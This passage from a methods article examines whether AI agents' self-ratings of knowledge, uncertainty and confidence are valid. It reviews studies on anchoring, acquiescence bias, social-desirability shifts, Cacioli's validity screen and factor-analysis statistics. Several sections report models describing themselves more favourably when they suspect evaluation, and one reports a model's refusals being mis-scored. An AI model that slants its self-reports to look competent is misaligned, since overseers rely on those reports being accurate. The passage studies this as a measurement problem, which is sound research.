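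Average grades fell for all eight models, and for seven of them the 95% interval for the change excluded zero. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's grades dropped by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. Measured in standard deviations, the largest drops were 0.71 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.67 for GPT-4.1. The share of texts that Claude passed fell by 22 percentage points.

The design doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier score, because the prompt added the attempt number at the same time. A closer analysis of GPT-4.1 found mixed evidence on how much the value of that score matters. On one creative-writing text, the average grade fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and to 4.36 when it included the full set of details. The first digit of the grade hardly depended on whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. But on a summary, the grade rose by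 about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score.

Warning the model to ignore the earlier details did not help on that summary, where grades fell by 0.46 with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step analysis made the drop larger, at 0.63. The warning worked in a separate test, where GPT-4.1 classified marketing messages by whether they followed the rules. Showing it an earlier wrong label cut its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but with the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the label. Leaving earlier scores out of the prompt is more dependable. For an agent that rates itself several times during a job, that means hiding its earlier ratings, at least in a test.

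### Carry-over within one reply

A model's earlier ratings can also anchor later ones in the same reply. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) report a possible example in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They gave 37 models profiles of real Lithuanian employees and asked the models to answer a 68-question workplace survey as each employee would. The models used less of the scale than the employees did and separated the survey's subscales less well. For 67% of pairs of related subscales, the models' answers to questions from different subscales correlated almost as strongly as their answers to questions from the same subscale, compared with 33% of pairs for the employees.

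Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model that starts out answering 4 to positive statements keeps giving that answer to similarly worded ones, even when they belong to a different subscale. They also suggest that the model may reduce a detailed profile to one general impression, such as "hardworking", which would be a form of halo effect. They offer both as hypotheses because they computed these statistics only for surveys answered in a single call.

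They did split the survey into several calls for five models and 30 of the profiles. Asking for each subscale separately shifted Llama 4 Maverick's scores by as much as 1.26 standard deviations, far more than run-to-run noise would produce. This shows that the format affects the answers, but not that separate calls make the subscales more distinct. The models were also playing other people, and separate calls may have led them to play each character less consistently.

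Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that actual self-ratings were much less sensitive to format. They tested four models on five tasks chosen to represent the easier half of their collection. Each model solved the task and gave either all seven ratings or only one. They compared the two sets of numbers with an intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when the numbers are identical and falls if one format gives consistently higher ratings. Agreement ranged from 0.75 to 0.97, and was at least 0.88 for effort, understanding, ability and confidence.

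They also replaced the numbers with ten phrases, from "not at all" to "completely / to the fullest extent". Agreement between the verbal and numeric ratings was 0.72 to 0.95 for the same four qualities, but only 0.55 to 0.61 for self-esteem. The change in wording may explain the lower agreement on self-esteem. On the numeric scale, 1 meant that the task had harmed the model's self-esteem and 10 that it had helped, so no effect would be a 5 or 6. The verbal scale covered only how far the task had helped, so no effect would be "not at all", which the researchers scored as 1.

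These results are hard to explain if the ratings are random. They are also evidence against a pure preference for certain digits, because the phrases contain no digits, although the model could still prefer a position, such as the third option from the top. The results also limit how much carry-over there can be between ratings. Suppose two ratings each agree at 0.90 between formats, and the differences come entirely from an influence both ratings share when the model gives them together. Their correlation would then be about 0.10 higher in the joint format. With agreement of 0.75, it could be 0.25 higher.

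High agreement between ratings given together and ratings given separately does not show that the ratings are distinct. A model would also give much the same numbers both ways if it based its ratings of effort, ability or understanding on one overall view of how well it did.

### A procedure for testing the numbers

The experimenter needs a set of finished tasks that vary in difficulty, saved so that the model can rate the same work many times.

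1. Collect the ratings in the normal format, twice. For each dimension, record the number of distinct values, the share of the three commonest and the typical difference between the two runs.
2. Change the range, for example to 0–20 and 0–73, and convert each rating to a share of its range. Check whether the tasks stay in the same order and whether the converted ratings stay roughly the same.
3. Change any example numbers in the instructions. Assign a low set, a high set or no examples at random, and calculate the pull with Huang and colleagues' formula, keeping the sign.
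4. Change the order of the questions, so that each dimension comes first on some runs and last on others. Include runs that ask for one rating at a time, and check whether the ratings correlate less in those runs than in a joint reply.
5. Where the software allows it, edit an earlier rating before the model gives the next one. If changing know from 0.90 to 0.30 moves uncertainty from 0.10 to 0.70 while the work stays the same, the uncertainty rating depends on the know rating as written.

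The size of each shift is most informative when compared with how much ratings differ between tasks. Suppose example values of 0.40 and 0.80 produce average know ratings of 0.72 and 0.84. The pull is the change in rating divided by the change in example value, which is 0.12 / 0.40, or 0.30. If know ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.05 across tasks, changing the example affects them more than changing the task typically does.

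Comparing the dimensions then helps identify the cause. If reversing the order changes only the ratings that used to come last, carry-over is the likely cause. If new example numbers shift the know and context ratings by the same amount, the two ratings share an influence unrelated to the work. That influence will inflate their correlation in any log that mixes sessions from before and after a change to the instructions, so an analyst should compute the correlation separately for each prompt version.

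## Checking for habitual agreement and approved self-description

Acquiescence and social desirability can also make ratings rise and fall together. Each produces a different pattern in the data, so they need separate tests.

### How agreement distorts a scale

A reverse-keyed item is a statement worded so that agreeing with it indicates less of the quality being measured. For example, "This material is unfamiliar to me" is a reverse-keyed version of "I know this material." Meyer and colleagues treat each answer as the sum of the quality, a response habit and noise. The quality moves the two answers in opposite directions, while a habit of agreeing raises both.

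Suppose the quality and the habit vary independently, and set noise aside. With Q for the variance of each quality and H for the variance of the habit,

correlation between positive statements about two unrelated qualities = H / (Q + H)

correlation between a statement and its opposite = (H − Q) / (H + Q).

| H as a multiple of Q | Two unrelated qualities | A quality and its opposite |
|---|---|---|
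| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

When the habit of agreeing varies as much as the quality being measured, unrelated ratings look moderately related and exact opposites look unrelated. An analyst could then conclude that "know" and "uncertainty" measure different things when one is the reverse of the other.

If an agent habitually adds 0.1 to every rating on every task, its averages rise but the correlations across its tasks stay the same, as long as the ratings don't hit the top of the scale. The habit distorts those correlations when its size varies between cases, as it may between models, or between sessions if a user's confident tone makes the agent more agreeable.

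### The agreement index and the corrected score

Here four invented models rate the same task from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Model | "I know this material" | "This material is unfamiliar to me" | Agreement index | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | +1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 5 | +1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The last two columns come from Meyer and colleagues' formulas:

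agreement index = (positive answer + reversed answer) / 2 − midpoint

corrected score = midpoint + (positive answer − reversed answer) / 2.

Models B and C give the same answer to the positive statement, but their corrected scores are 4 and 2. The two columns of answers have a correlation of 0, although the statements are opposites.

The correction assumes that the habit of agreeing shifts answers to both wordings equally and that the scale has room for the full shift. Suppose a model should score 5 on a 1-to-5 scale, but its habit adds 1 point to each answer. It can only answer 5 to the original wording and 2 to the reversed one, so its corrected score is 4.5 instead of 5.

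Misreading the reversed item is a bigger problem. A model that overlooks the reversal will answer 5 to both items when it knows the material and 1 to both when it doesn't. Its corrected score is 3 in both cases, so the difference in knowledge shows up only in the agreement index.

Each dimension needs its own reversed question, preferably without a "not" that a model could miss. Using Empirica's know and uncertainty ratings as a ready-made pair would assume that uncertainty is the opposite of know, which is the question being tested.

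The analyst also has to reverse the scores on reverse-worded questions before combining or comparing answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, corrected their earlier workplace survey study, which had reversed the human scores but not the models' scores on 13 of the 68 questions. The correction changed the ranking of the models, but not the main conclusion that their answers couldn't replace human ones.

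### Early and later results from personality questionnaires

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Its measure of agreement, which is twice the index above, was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on a five-point scale. The average for about a million people was close to zero, and GPT-4's figure was higher than 89% of people's.

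Meyer and colleagues looked for the same habit in 56 newer models. For each personality trait, they correlated a model's average answer to the positive items with its average answer to the reversed ones. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, this correlation should be negative, and in nearly 21,000 people it ran from −0.69 to −0.82. Across the models it was positive for all five traits, from 0.61 to 0.81. The share of the differences that comes from the habit is

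(1 + correlation) / 2,

which gives 81% to 90% for the models and 9% to 16% for people.

These percentages describe differences between models, so even a modest habit would produce high percentages if the models had similar trait scores. But the habit was also large in absolute terms. Across several instruments, it averaged 0.23 points for commercial models and 0.48 for models with downloadable weights, compared with 0.09 for the average person. Missed negations don't seem to explain the habit, because dropping the reversed items that contained a negation changed the correlations by at most 0.08.

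The researchers also compared 29 instruments with different shares of reversed items. When few or no items were reversed, the average correlation between items was 0.61, and Cronbach's alpha, the usual reliability statistic, ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. When about half were reversed, the average correlation fell to near zero. High internal consistency on a scale like Empirica's or Bhattacharyya's, where nearly every question is worded in the same direction, could therefore come from habitual agreement alone.

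Meyer and colleagues suggest that reversing the number scale on half the items might work without any rewording. On those items, an agent would rate its knowledge from 0 for complete to 1 for none. Nobody had tested this when they proposed it, and reversing the scale on every item did not help.

### Which way the bias ran in 38,000 questions

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for habitual agreement using questions with known answers. The study used nine classification tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. GPT-4o and four open models answered 7,595 questions in five wordings each. For a task about definitions, the neutral wording offered the labels "Definition" and "Other". Three other wordings asked whether the sentence defined a term, whether the model agreed that it did, and whether the model disagreed. The fifth used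 the phrase "don't you agree".

In English, models gave 31% to 203% more "no" answers to a plain yes/no question than they had given second-label answers to the neutral question. Braun also counted more "no" answers to the "disagree" question in four of the five models, and concluded that models lean towards the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

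Braun's published counts point to a different conclusion. The neutral question was a biased baseline because the models leaned heavily towards the first label. On one task, Llama 3.1 8B answered "Cap" for 1,241 of 1,246 liability clauses, but only about half of those clauses contained a cap. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 80% with the yes/no wording, so many of the extra "no" answers were corrections.

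The comparison for the "disagree" question is also flawed, because Braun compared the number of "no" answers with choices of the second label, while "No, I don't disagree" means choosing the first. In English, Llama 3.1 8B chose the first label 2,915 times but answered "no" to the "disagree" question only 1,390 times. All five models answered "no" to this question less often than their neutral choices implied.

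A check that avoids the neutral question is to add up the "yes" answers to "do you agree" and "do you disagree". A consistent respondent says yes to exactly one of them. These are the totals for the 3,394 English questions in Braun's counts:

| Model | Yes to "agree" | Yes to "disagree" | Yes answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 1.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 1.20 |
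| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 0.98 |

By this measure, four models tended to answer "yes", and GPT-4o showed almost no such tendency. The Polish totals are above 1 for all five models, and the German totals range from 0.85 to 1.34. Some of the excess over 1 could come from models misreading "disagree" as "agree", which would fit Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma. That misreading can't explain the result for Llama 3.3 70B, which answered "yes" to "disagree" more than twice as often as to "agree".

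### Whether "acquiescence" is the right name

Braun points out that a preference for the word "no" differs from both acquiescence and its opposite, because "no" can express agreement. Later studies found habits tied to particular words and question forms. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight models in six languages to judge moral stories, using both "Was it wrong?" and "Was it right?". Every combination of model and language favoured "no". The average effect was 11 percentage points in each direction, so a model evenly split overall would call an act wrong 39% of the time when asked if it was wrong, and 61% when asked if it was right.

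They also asked the model negative questions such as "Wasn't it wrong?". The opening yes or no contradicted the rest of the sentence in 31% of replies, compared with 3% for plain questions, when "yes" was read in the usual way as affirming the word in the question ("yes, it was wrong"). Counting "yes" answers to "don't you agree" is therefore a poor test of agreement.

The direction also varies between models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". It scores each model by its accuracy on questions where the answer is yes or on those where it is no, whichever is lower, so a model that always says yes scores zero. Meyer and colleagues also found models on both sides of the neutral point, so they call the habit a directional response bias.

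Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters shows how much a model's agreement depends on the word "yes" itself. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measured how adding "right?" to a question changes the rate of affirmative answers. For one model, MythoMax, the rate rose by 32 points when the options were yes and no, but by only 4 when they were A and B and the letter meaning "yes" alternated. For Qwen 2.5 72B, a 16-point rise disappeared with letters. Decreases were much more likely to remain, and 48 of the 49 models with a clear decrease still showed one with letters.

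The term "acquiescence" is best reserved for a model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite, even when the answer options are letters instead of words. When the model answers with a number from 0 to 1, there may be no statement to agree with, so "a preference for high numbers" is more accurate.

### Approved self-description

A model trying to look competent would rate its knowledge higher and its unfamiliarity lower, and so would a model that knows more. Reverse-keyed items can't separate these cases, so a score corrected for habitual agreement still reflects both knowledge and the attempt to look competent. To detect social desirability, an experimenter has to change the model's reason to look competent while keeping the task the same.

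In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire, asking between one and 20 questions at a time and starting a fresh session for each batch. When GPT-4 saw 20 questions together instead of one, its scores for the four socially approved traits rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points on a five-point scale, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average change was 1.2 times the standard deviation among people. Every model's scores shifted in the approved direction, though some only slightly.

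A larger batch gives a model more clues that it is taking a personality test, but it also lets earlier answers influence later ones. Asking GPT-4 a single question removed that influence, and when it was told that the question came from a personality survey, its answers shifted about as much as with five questions at a time. Using only reversed items cut the overall shift from about 0.8 points to 0.4. A habit of agreeing may therefore have caused part of the original effect, but it could not have raised four traits and lowered the fifth when all the items were reversed.

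These experiments date from 2023, but Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, found large shifts in nine newer models. Each model played 50 invented people with known personalities, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. The researchers measured the shift as

average change in score / standard deviation of the changes,

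with the sign set so that a positive value means a move in the approved direction. This measure can be large for a small change if everyone changes by about the same amount. It also shows how far a model can shift when told to, which may be more than it shifts unprompted, and any flattering answers in the honest condition go uncounted.

To counter this, the researchers made models choose between two about equally appealing statements on different traits. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each statement's desirability on a nine-point scale, then formed 30 pairs whose ratings differed by at most 0.18 points. The paired format reduced the shift substantially, and the scores still largely matched the personalities the researchers had assigned.

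Paired choices complicate tests of whether dimensions are distinct. If the analyst just counts how often each dimension is chosen, the counts add up to a fixed total, so one can rise only if another falls. With seven dimensions that vary equally, this makes the average correlation −1/6, or about −0.17, whatever the ratings mean. Okada and colleagues avoided this by using a statistical model to estimate a separate strength for each trait from the choices.

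For a coding agent, the simplest experiment is to save some finished work and vary what the agent is told about how its ratings will be used. Some copies of the prompt could mention a private log, while others could say that a reviewer will judge the agent's competence, or that overconfidence counts against it. If the know, clarity and coherence ratings shift together, that would suggest they all reflect self-presentation. The approved answer may be the lower rating if post-training favoured modesty.

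### Cacioli's validity screen

Clinical personality tests include validity scales, which detect patterns such as answering "true" to everything before anyone interprets the results. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, applied this idea to AI models' confidence in their answers. Twenty models answered 524 items, and after each answer they chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was right.

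The main indices are named after clinical scales and use four counts: a for right answers kept, b for wrong answers kept, c for right answers withdrawn and d for wrong answers withdrawn.

| Index | Formula | A high value means |
|---|---|---|
| L | b / (b + d) | the model keeps its wrong answers |
| K | wrong answers bet on / all wrong answers | it bets on its wrong answers |
| F | withdrawals / items, using only items that at least 85% of models keep | it withdraws answers that other models keep |
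| Fp | c / (a + c) | it withdraws its right answers |
| RBS | Fp − (1 − L) | it withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones |
| TRIN | the larger of (a + b) and (c + d), divided by all answers | it nearly always makes the same choice |

The original analysis, from April 2026, flagged four models as invalid. For the other sixteen, the average correlation between keeping an answer and the answer being right was 0.18. For the flagged four, it was −0.20, as though they tended to keep wrong answers and withdraw right ones. The analysis also reported that two dimensions accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the indices, as the clinical parallel would suggest.

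Much of this follows from the formulas. RBS is just L + Fp − 1, so it adds nothing once L and Fp are known. The correlation between keeping an answer and its being right is also tied to RBS:

correlation = −RBS × √(share right × share wrong / (share kept × share withdrawn)).

Any model flagged for a positive RBS must have a negative correlation, so comparing the correlations of flagged and unflagged models partly repeats the rule used to flag them. F and Fp also overlap, with a correlation of 0.98, because most models keep most of their right answers.

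The group of four was also too small to support a general claim. The four models' correlations averaged −0.20, but DeepSeek-R1's was −0.80, so the other three must have averaged about zero, and R1 accounted for all of the apparent inversion.

In the April analysis, Cacioli acknowledged the algebraic overlap but replied that the difference between the groups remained when any single model was removed. That is plausible, since an average near zero is still below 0.18. But it supports only the weaker claim that the flagged models' choices carried little information, and it doesn't remove the circularity. Cacioli also argued that the screen needs no assumption about introspection, because it tests only whether the choices carry information about correctness. This is a sound defence of the screen's purpose, though not of the results.

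In November 2026, Cacioli published a correction that replaced the April results. R1 had declined to answer 71 of the 72 free-text questions, and the test software recorded nearly all those refusals as answers that R1 kept and bet on. The scoring then marked them wrong. Without the free-text questions, R1's correlation is 0.03. Cacioli also withdrew the finding of two dimensions because some of the indices determine others exactly.

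The corrected screen uses the remaining 452 items and accounts for sampling error. It classifies a model as invalid if L is at least 0.95, Fp is at least 0.50 or RBS is above zero, provided the confidence interval gives enough support. A model is valid only if its withdrawals reliably track its errors. Models that are neither valid nor invalid are classified as indeterminate.

Fifteen models now count as valid, four as indeterminate and only R1 as invalid. R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking kept 26 of 27, but neither made enough errors to be classified with confidence. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano showed no detectable link between withdrawals and errors. No model reliably kept wrong answers more often than right ones.

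The new rule is still circular, since a model now needs a clearly positive correlation to count as valid. Cacioli concedes that the screen detects no more than a direct test of that correlation would, but presents it as a useful diagnostic because L and Fp show whether a model keeps everything or withdraws everything. The verdicts also vary with the items used. When Cacioli screened random halves of the items, only six of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time.

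When models rate their confidence from 0 to 100, whether they pass the validity screen depends on the cut-off for high confidence. With a cut-off of 50, 24 of 33 models were classed as invalid on a set of knowledge questions because they rarely gave a lower number. With cut-offs from 90 to 95, 28 or 29 were classed as valid. The same caution applies to *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026), in which all seven small models failed an earlier version of the screen with a cut-off of 50. Their AUROCs were 0.53 to 0.68, so the ratings contained a little information that this cut-off discarded.

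### What to do when a model fails

A hypothetical agent attempts 200 tasks regardless of its ratings. It rates "know" at 0.70 or more on 150 of the 160 tasks that succeed and on 38 of the 40 that fail. L is 38/40, or 0.95, and Fp is 10/160, or 0.06. RBS is about 0.01, so the threshold would stop successful tasks slightly more often than failed ones. Cacioli's screen would still return "indeterminate", because a firm verdict at an L of 0.95 takes 139 failures and this agent has only 40.

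The first step is to read the raw replies and remove refusals, missing answers and any numbers that the software filled in. The R1 result shows how much these can matter. What to do next depends on the pattern:

- If the agent gives high ratings to nearly everything, try a question that makes low ratings easier to give, or a higher threshold. Then test the change on new tasks.
- If it gives low ratings to nearly everything, try a lower threshold or another wording.
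- If its ratings point the wrong way, don't use them, and don't simply reverse them unless the inversion holds up on new tasks.
- If there are too few failures, collect more, preferably by adding harder tasks.

Changing the question format can greatly improve a model's results. R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking all did poorly with keep-or-withdraw choices, but their ratings from 0 to 100 separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Three Gemma 3 models passed with keep-or-withdraw choices but scored only 0.50 to 0.58 with numerical ratings. A pass therefore applies only to the format, kind of task and threshold tested.

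L and Fp make sense for ratings that should predict success, such as know, but not for impact. A failed screen is also little evidence of whether know and context are distinct. If a model fails because it rates nearly every task high, the analyst should report its result separately and not interpret its correlations until a better question produces ratings that vary with the task.

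## Counting the dimensions in a set of ratings

If an agent's ratings vary with the task and don't just reflect a habit of agreeing, an analyst can ask how many separate qualities they track. One small invented dataset is enough to show how most of the methods work. An agent answers four questions on each of 200 tasks, two about how much it knows and two about how uncertain it is. The analyst reverses the uncertainty scores, so a high number is favourable on all four, and gets these correlations:

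| | know 1 | know 2 | uncertainty 1 | uncertainty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| know 1 | 1 | | | |
| know 2 | 0.80 | 1 | | |
| uncertainty 1 (reversed) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | |
| uncertainty 2 (reversed) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 1 |

### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) compares the correlations between dimensions with those within them:

HTMT = average correlation between dimensions / √(average correlation within A × average correlation within B)

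= 0.71 / √(0.80 × 0.75) = 0.92.

This is the correction for attenuation again, with the correlation between two wordings used as the reliability of a single question. If analysts averaged each pair of questions and correlated the averages, they would get 0.80, which they could mistake for evidence of two related but separate qualities. The ratio estimates what that correlation would be without the noise.

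Researchers usually treat a ratio above 0.85, or above 0.90 on a more lenient rule, as a failure to show that two dimensions are distinct. The invented agent's ratio exceeds both cut-offs. Another approach is to test whether the ratio is below 1. With 200 tasks and normally distributed ratings, the 95% interval runs from about 0.87 to 0.97, which excludes 1, so know and uncertainty are not quite the same thing. With 50 tasks it would run from 0.82 to 1.02, which includes 1, so the result would be inconclusive. The cut-offs are stricter than this test because they require a difference large enough to matter, not just any difference. *Heuristics versus statistics in discriminant validity testing* (2019) compared the two approaches in simulations and found further evidence that the ratio is robust.

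A habit of agreeing could explain even the small gap between 0.92 and 1, without any difference between knowledge and uncertainty. Suppose all four answers reflect one judgement plus this habit. Once the analyst reverses the uncertainty scores, the habit raises the correlations within each pair and lowers those between pairs. If it accounted for only about 3% of the variation in each answer, it would lower the ratio from 1 to 0.92.

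Near-duplicate wording has a similar effect. If the two questions in each pair were so alike that their answers correlated at 0.95, the ratio would be 0.75 and the agent would pass, even though the relationship between "know" and "uncertainty" hadn't changed.

The ratio also assumes that every question reflects its dimension equally well. *HTMT2* (Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler, 2021) relaxes this assumption by using geometric means. Mixed signs can also distort the ratio. If the analyst forgot to reverse one uncertainty question, the correlations of 0.71 and −0.71 would cancel out. The statistics program SmartPLS avoids this by ignoring the signs, but that also turns chance correlations on either side of zero into positive ones. Reversing the scores before calculating the ratio is safer.

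An older test, the Fornell–Larcker criterion, is much easier to pass. It takes the share of variation that a dimension explains in its own questions and requires the square root of that share to exceed the dimension's correlation with every other dimension. If the analyst uses the average of each pair to represent its dimension, the square roots are 0.95 for know and 0.94 for uncertainty. The averages correlate at 0.80, so the agent passes. It would pass even if both pairs measured the same thing, because noise would lower the correlation between the averages to 0.87.

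*AI Psychometrics* (2026) used this criterion to conclude that questionnaire answers from two GPT and two Llama models distinguish three constructs. For GPT-4o, the highest correlation between constructs was 0.62 and the lowest square root was 0.88. This margin is wide enough that a stricter test might well have given the same result, but passing this one is weak evidence.

### Eigenvalues and parallel analysis

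Empirica's thirteen ratings form 78 pairs, too many to interpret one at a time. Principal component analysis uses the correlations for all 78 pairs together. It finds the weighted sum of the ratings that varies most across tasks, then the next most variable sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variance of each sum is called its eigenvalue. If every rating has a variance of 1 and the squared weights in each sum add up to 1, the eigenvalues add up to the number of ratings.

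For four ratings that all correlate at 0.70, the first component weights each rating by 0.5, and its variance is

0.25 × (4 + 12 × 0.70) = 3.1.

The largest eigenvalue is 3.1, which is 77.5% of the total of 4, and the other three are 0.3 each. In the invented dataset, the eigenvalues are 3.195, 0.355, 0.250 and 0.200. The difference between the "know" and "uncertainty" ratings appears only in the second eigenvalue, which is slightly larger than the two after it.

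No fixed percentage of variance explained by the first component proves that a set of ratings has a single dimension. If thirteen noisy ratings of one judgement correlate with one another at 0.30, the first component explains only 35% of the variance.

Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, asks instead whether a component is larger than chance would produce. In the version that *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) describes, the steps are:

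1. Shuffle each column of ratings separately. Each rating keeps its favourite numbers but loses any link with the others.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues of the shuffled table, and repeat several hundred times.
3. Keep the first component if its real eigenvalue beats the shuffled ones, then try the second, and stop at the first failure.

Horn compared each eigenvalue with the average of its random counterparts. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes a stricter rule that uses the 95th percentile instead. For four ratings and 200 tasks, the shuffled eigenvalues would average roughly 1.2 for the first component and just over 1 for the second, so the invented data yield one component.

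That result is less informative than it looks, because the scale has only two questions per dimension. A second component would pass here only if the heterotrait-monotrait ratio were below about 0.5, whereas with six questions per dimension it would pass at just under 0.8. Parallel analysis can therefore count two clearly different qualities as one when a scale asks few questions about each.

When parallel analysis errs, though, it more often finds too many dimensions. *Deterministic parallel analysis* cites an early simulation study in which about 65% of its errors were overestimates. Its accuracy also depends heavily on sample size. *A systematic approach to identify and evaluate missing data patterns and mechanisms* (2020) simulated 36 kinds of dataset at each of three sizes, all with some answers missing. With 1,000 cases, parallel analysis found the right number of components at least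 95% of the time for all 36 kinds. With 250 cases it did so for 31, and with 100 cases for only 14. A comparison of 50 models has half as many cases as the smallest of these datasets.

Other rules can give very different answers. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) applied several to a very large set of software measurements. Parallel analysis suggested 21 factors, the Kaiser rule of counting eigenvalues above 1 suggested five, and theory suggested six. The tutorial tentatively settled on seven. An analyst should report each rule's result and check whether the main conclusion depends on the choice.

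### Loadings and rotation

Factor analysis is closely related to component analysis, but it tries to separate what the ratings share from the noise in each one. A loading is the strength of the link between a rating and a factor. Once the analyst has chosen the number of factors, many different sets of loadings fit the data equally well, and rotation is the choice among them. Here are two rotations of a two-factor solution for the invented dataset:

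| Question | Correlated factors: first | Correlated factors: second | Uncorrelated factors: first | Uncorrelated factors: second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| know 1 and 2 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| uncertainty 1 and 2 (reversed) | 0 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.72 |

The factors in the left-hand solution correlate at 0.92, although their loadings look like two clean dimensions. Publishing only the loadings would hide that correlation, which is the most important number. The right-hand solution uses varimax, a common rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated, so the overlap appears as substantial loadings on both. Both solutions reproduce the original correlations exactly. When the dimensions may be related, it is better to let the factors correlate and report the correlation.

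Low loadings are also easy to misread. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) used varimax to compare human and model ratings of feedback for students. In the model's ratings, two kinds of advice had no loading as high as 0.30 on any of five factors, which the paper interpreted as a sign of a more separate rating pattern. But a loading of 0.30 means that the factor explains only 9% of the rating's variation. The rest could be a distinct quality or just noise, and distinguishing the two requires repeated ratings. A rating can also look unrelated to the others because its scores vary little. In the same study, clarity barely correlated with the rest of the scale, mainly because nearly all the feedback was clear.

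Factors can also come from the wording of the questions. The software package *semanticfa* (2026) computes a factor structure without any respondents, using numerical representations of what each question means. A language model could produce the same structure by giving similar answers to similar sentences. An analyst can check for this by comparing the factors in the ratings with those computed from the wording alone.

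### Confirmatory fit and congruence

In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst specifies the factors in advance, instead of deriving them from the data as in the methods above, and checks how well the resulting model reproduces the correlations. For the invented data, a model with separate know and uncertainty factors fits exactly. A model with one factor gives a chi-square statistic of about 14 on 2 degrees of freedom, a misfit that would arise by chance about one time in a thousand. With only 50 tasks, the statistic would be about 3.4 and the analyst couldn't reject the one-factor model.

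The one-factor model fits well by one popular measure and poorly by another, so someone who reported only one of them could defend either conclusion. The comparative fit index, which measures improvement over a model with no correlations, is 0.98, and researchers usually accept 0.95 or more. The root mean square error of approximation, which measures misfit per degree of freedom, is 0.17, well above the usual limit of 0.06 or 0.08.

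A good fit doesn't establish what a factor measures. In this dataset, every question about knowing is worded in one direction and every question about uncertainty in the other, so the second factor could reflect the slight tendency to agree described earlier rather than a separate dimension. To tell these explanations apart, each dimension would need questions worded in both directions.

To see whether a factor is the same in two models, analysts often use Tucker's congruence coefficient, which compares two columns of loadings, a and b:

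congruence = sum of (a × b) / √(sum of a² × sum of b²).

A congruence coefficient of 0.85 to 0.94 usually counts as fair similarity, and 0.95 or more as equality. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* notes that the proposed cut-offs range from 0.80 to 0.95 and are mostly rules of thumb. The coefficient tends to be high when all the loadings are positive, even if the factors differ. Suppose one model's factor has loadings of 0.9 on both know questions and 0.3 on both uncertainty questions, while another model's has 0.6 on all four. Their congruence is 0.89, although the first factor is mostly about knowledge and the second is equally about knowledge and uncertainty. High congruence also can't show that a factor measures anything useful, because two models could have the same response habit.

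### When uncertainty is one minus know

If an agent reads "uncertainty" as one minus "know", the two ratings correlate at −1 by definition. The correlation would then be a fact about the agent's vocabulary and no evidence about how knowledge and doubt are related. The two should part in some situations, though:

| Situation | know | uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar bug in familiar code | high | low |
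| An unfamiliar system with no documentation | low | high |
| An expert in tax law reads a clause that courts have interpreted in two ways | high | high |
| An agent that knows the login code well is told to "make login stricter" | high | high |
| An agent that knows no chemistry is asked for a boiling point printed in the supplied document | low | low |

Ordinary work may contain few tasks like the last three. Suppose an agent rates honestly and treats the two qualities as separate. Of 100 logged tasks, 45 are high on know and low on uncertainty, 45 are the reverse, five are high on both, and five are low on both. The correlation between the two ratings is −0.80. In a test set with 25 tasks of each kind, the same agent's ratings would have a correlation of 0. An analyst who suspects that uncertainty is just the complement of know should therefore collect more of the unusual cases and check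 whether the two ratings still add up to about 1. If an agent gives the ambiguous tax clause 0.9 for know and 0.1 for uncertainty, the second rating adds no information to the first.

Definitions have forced correlations in other scoring systems for language models. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, scored seven models on six dimensions using four sets of questions. Correctness and efficiency correlated at 0.92, which the researchers call structural because the efficiency formula contains the correctness score. They also calculated partial correlations, which estimate how two scores relate once a third is held constant:

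partial correlation of A and B given C = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²) × (1 − r_BC²)).

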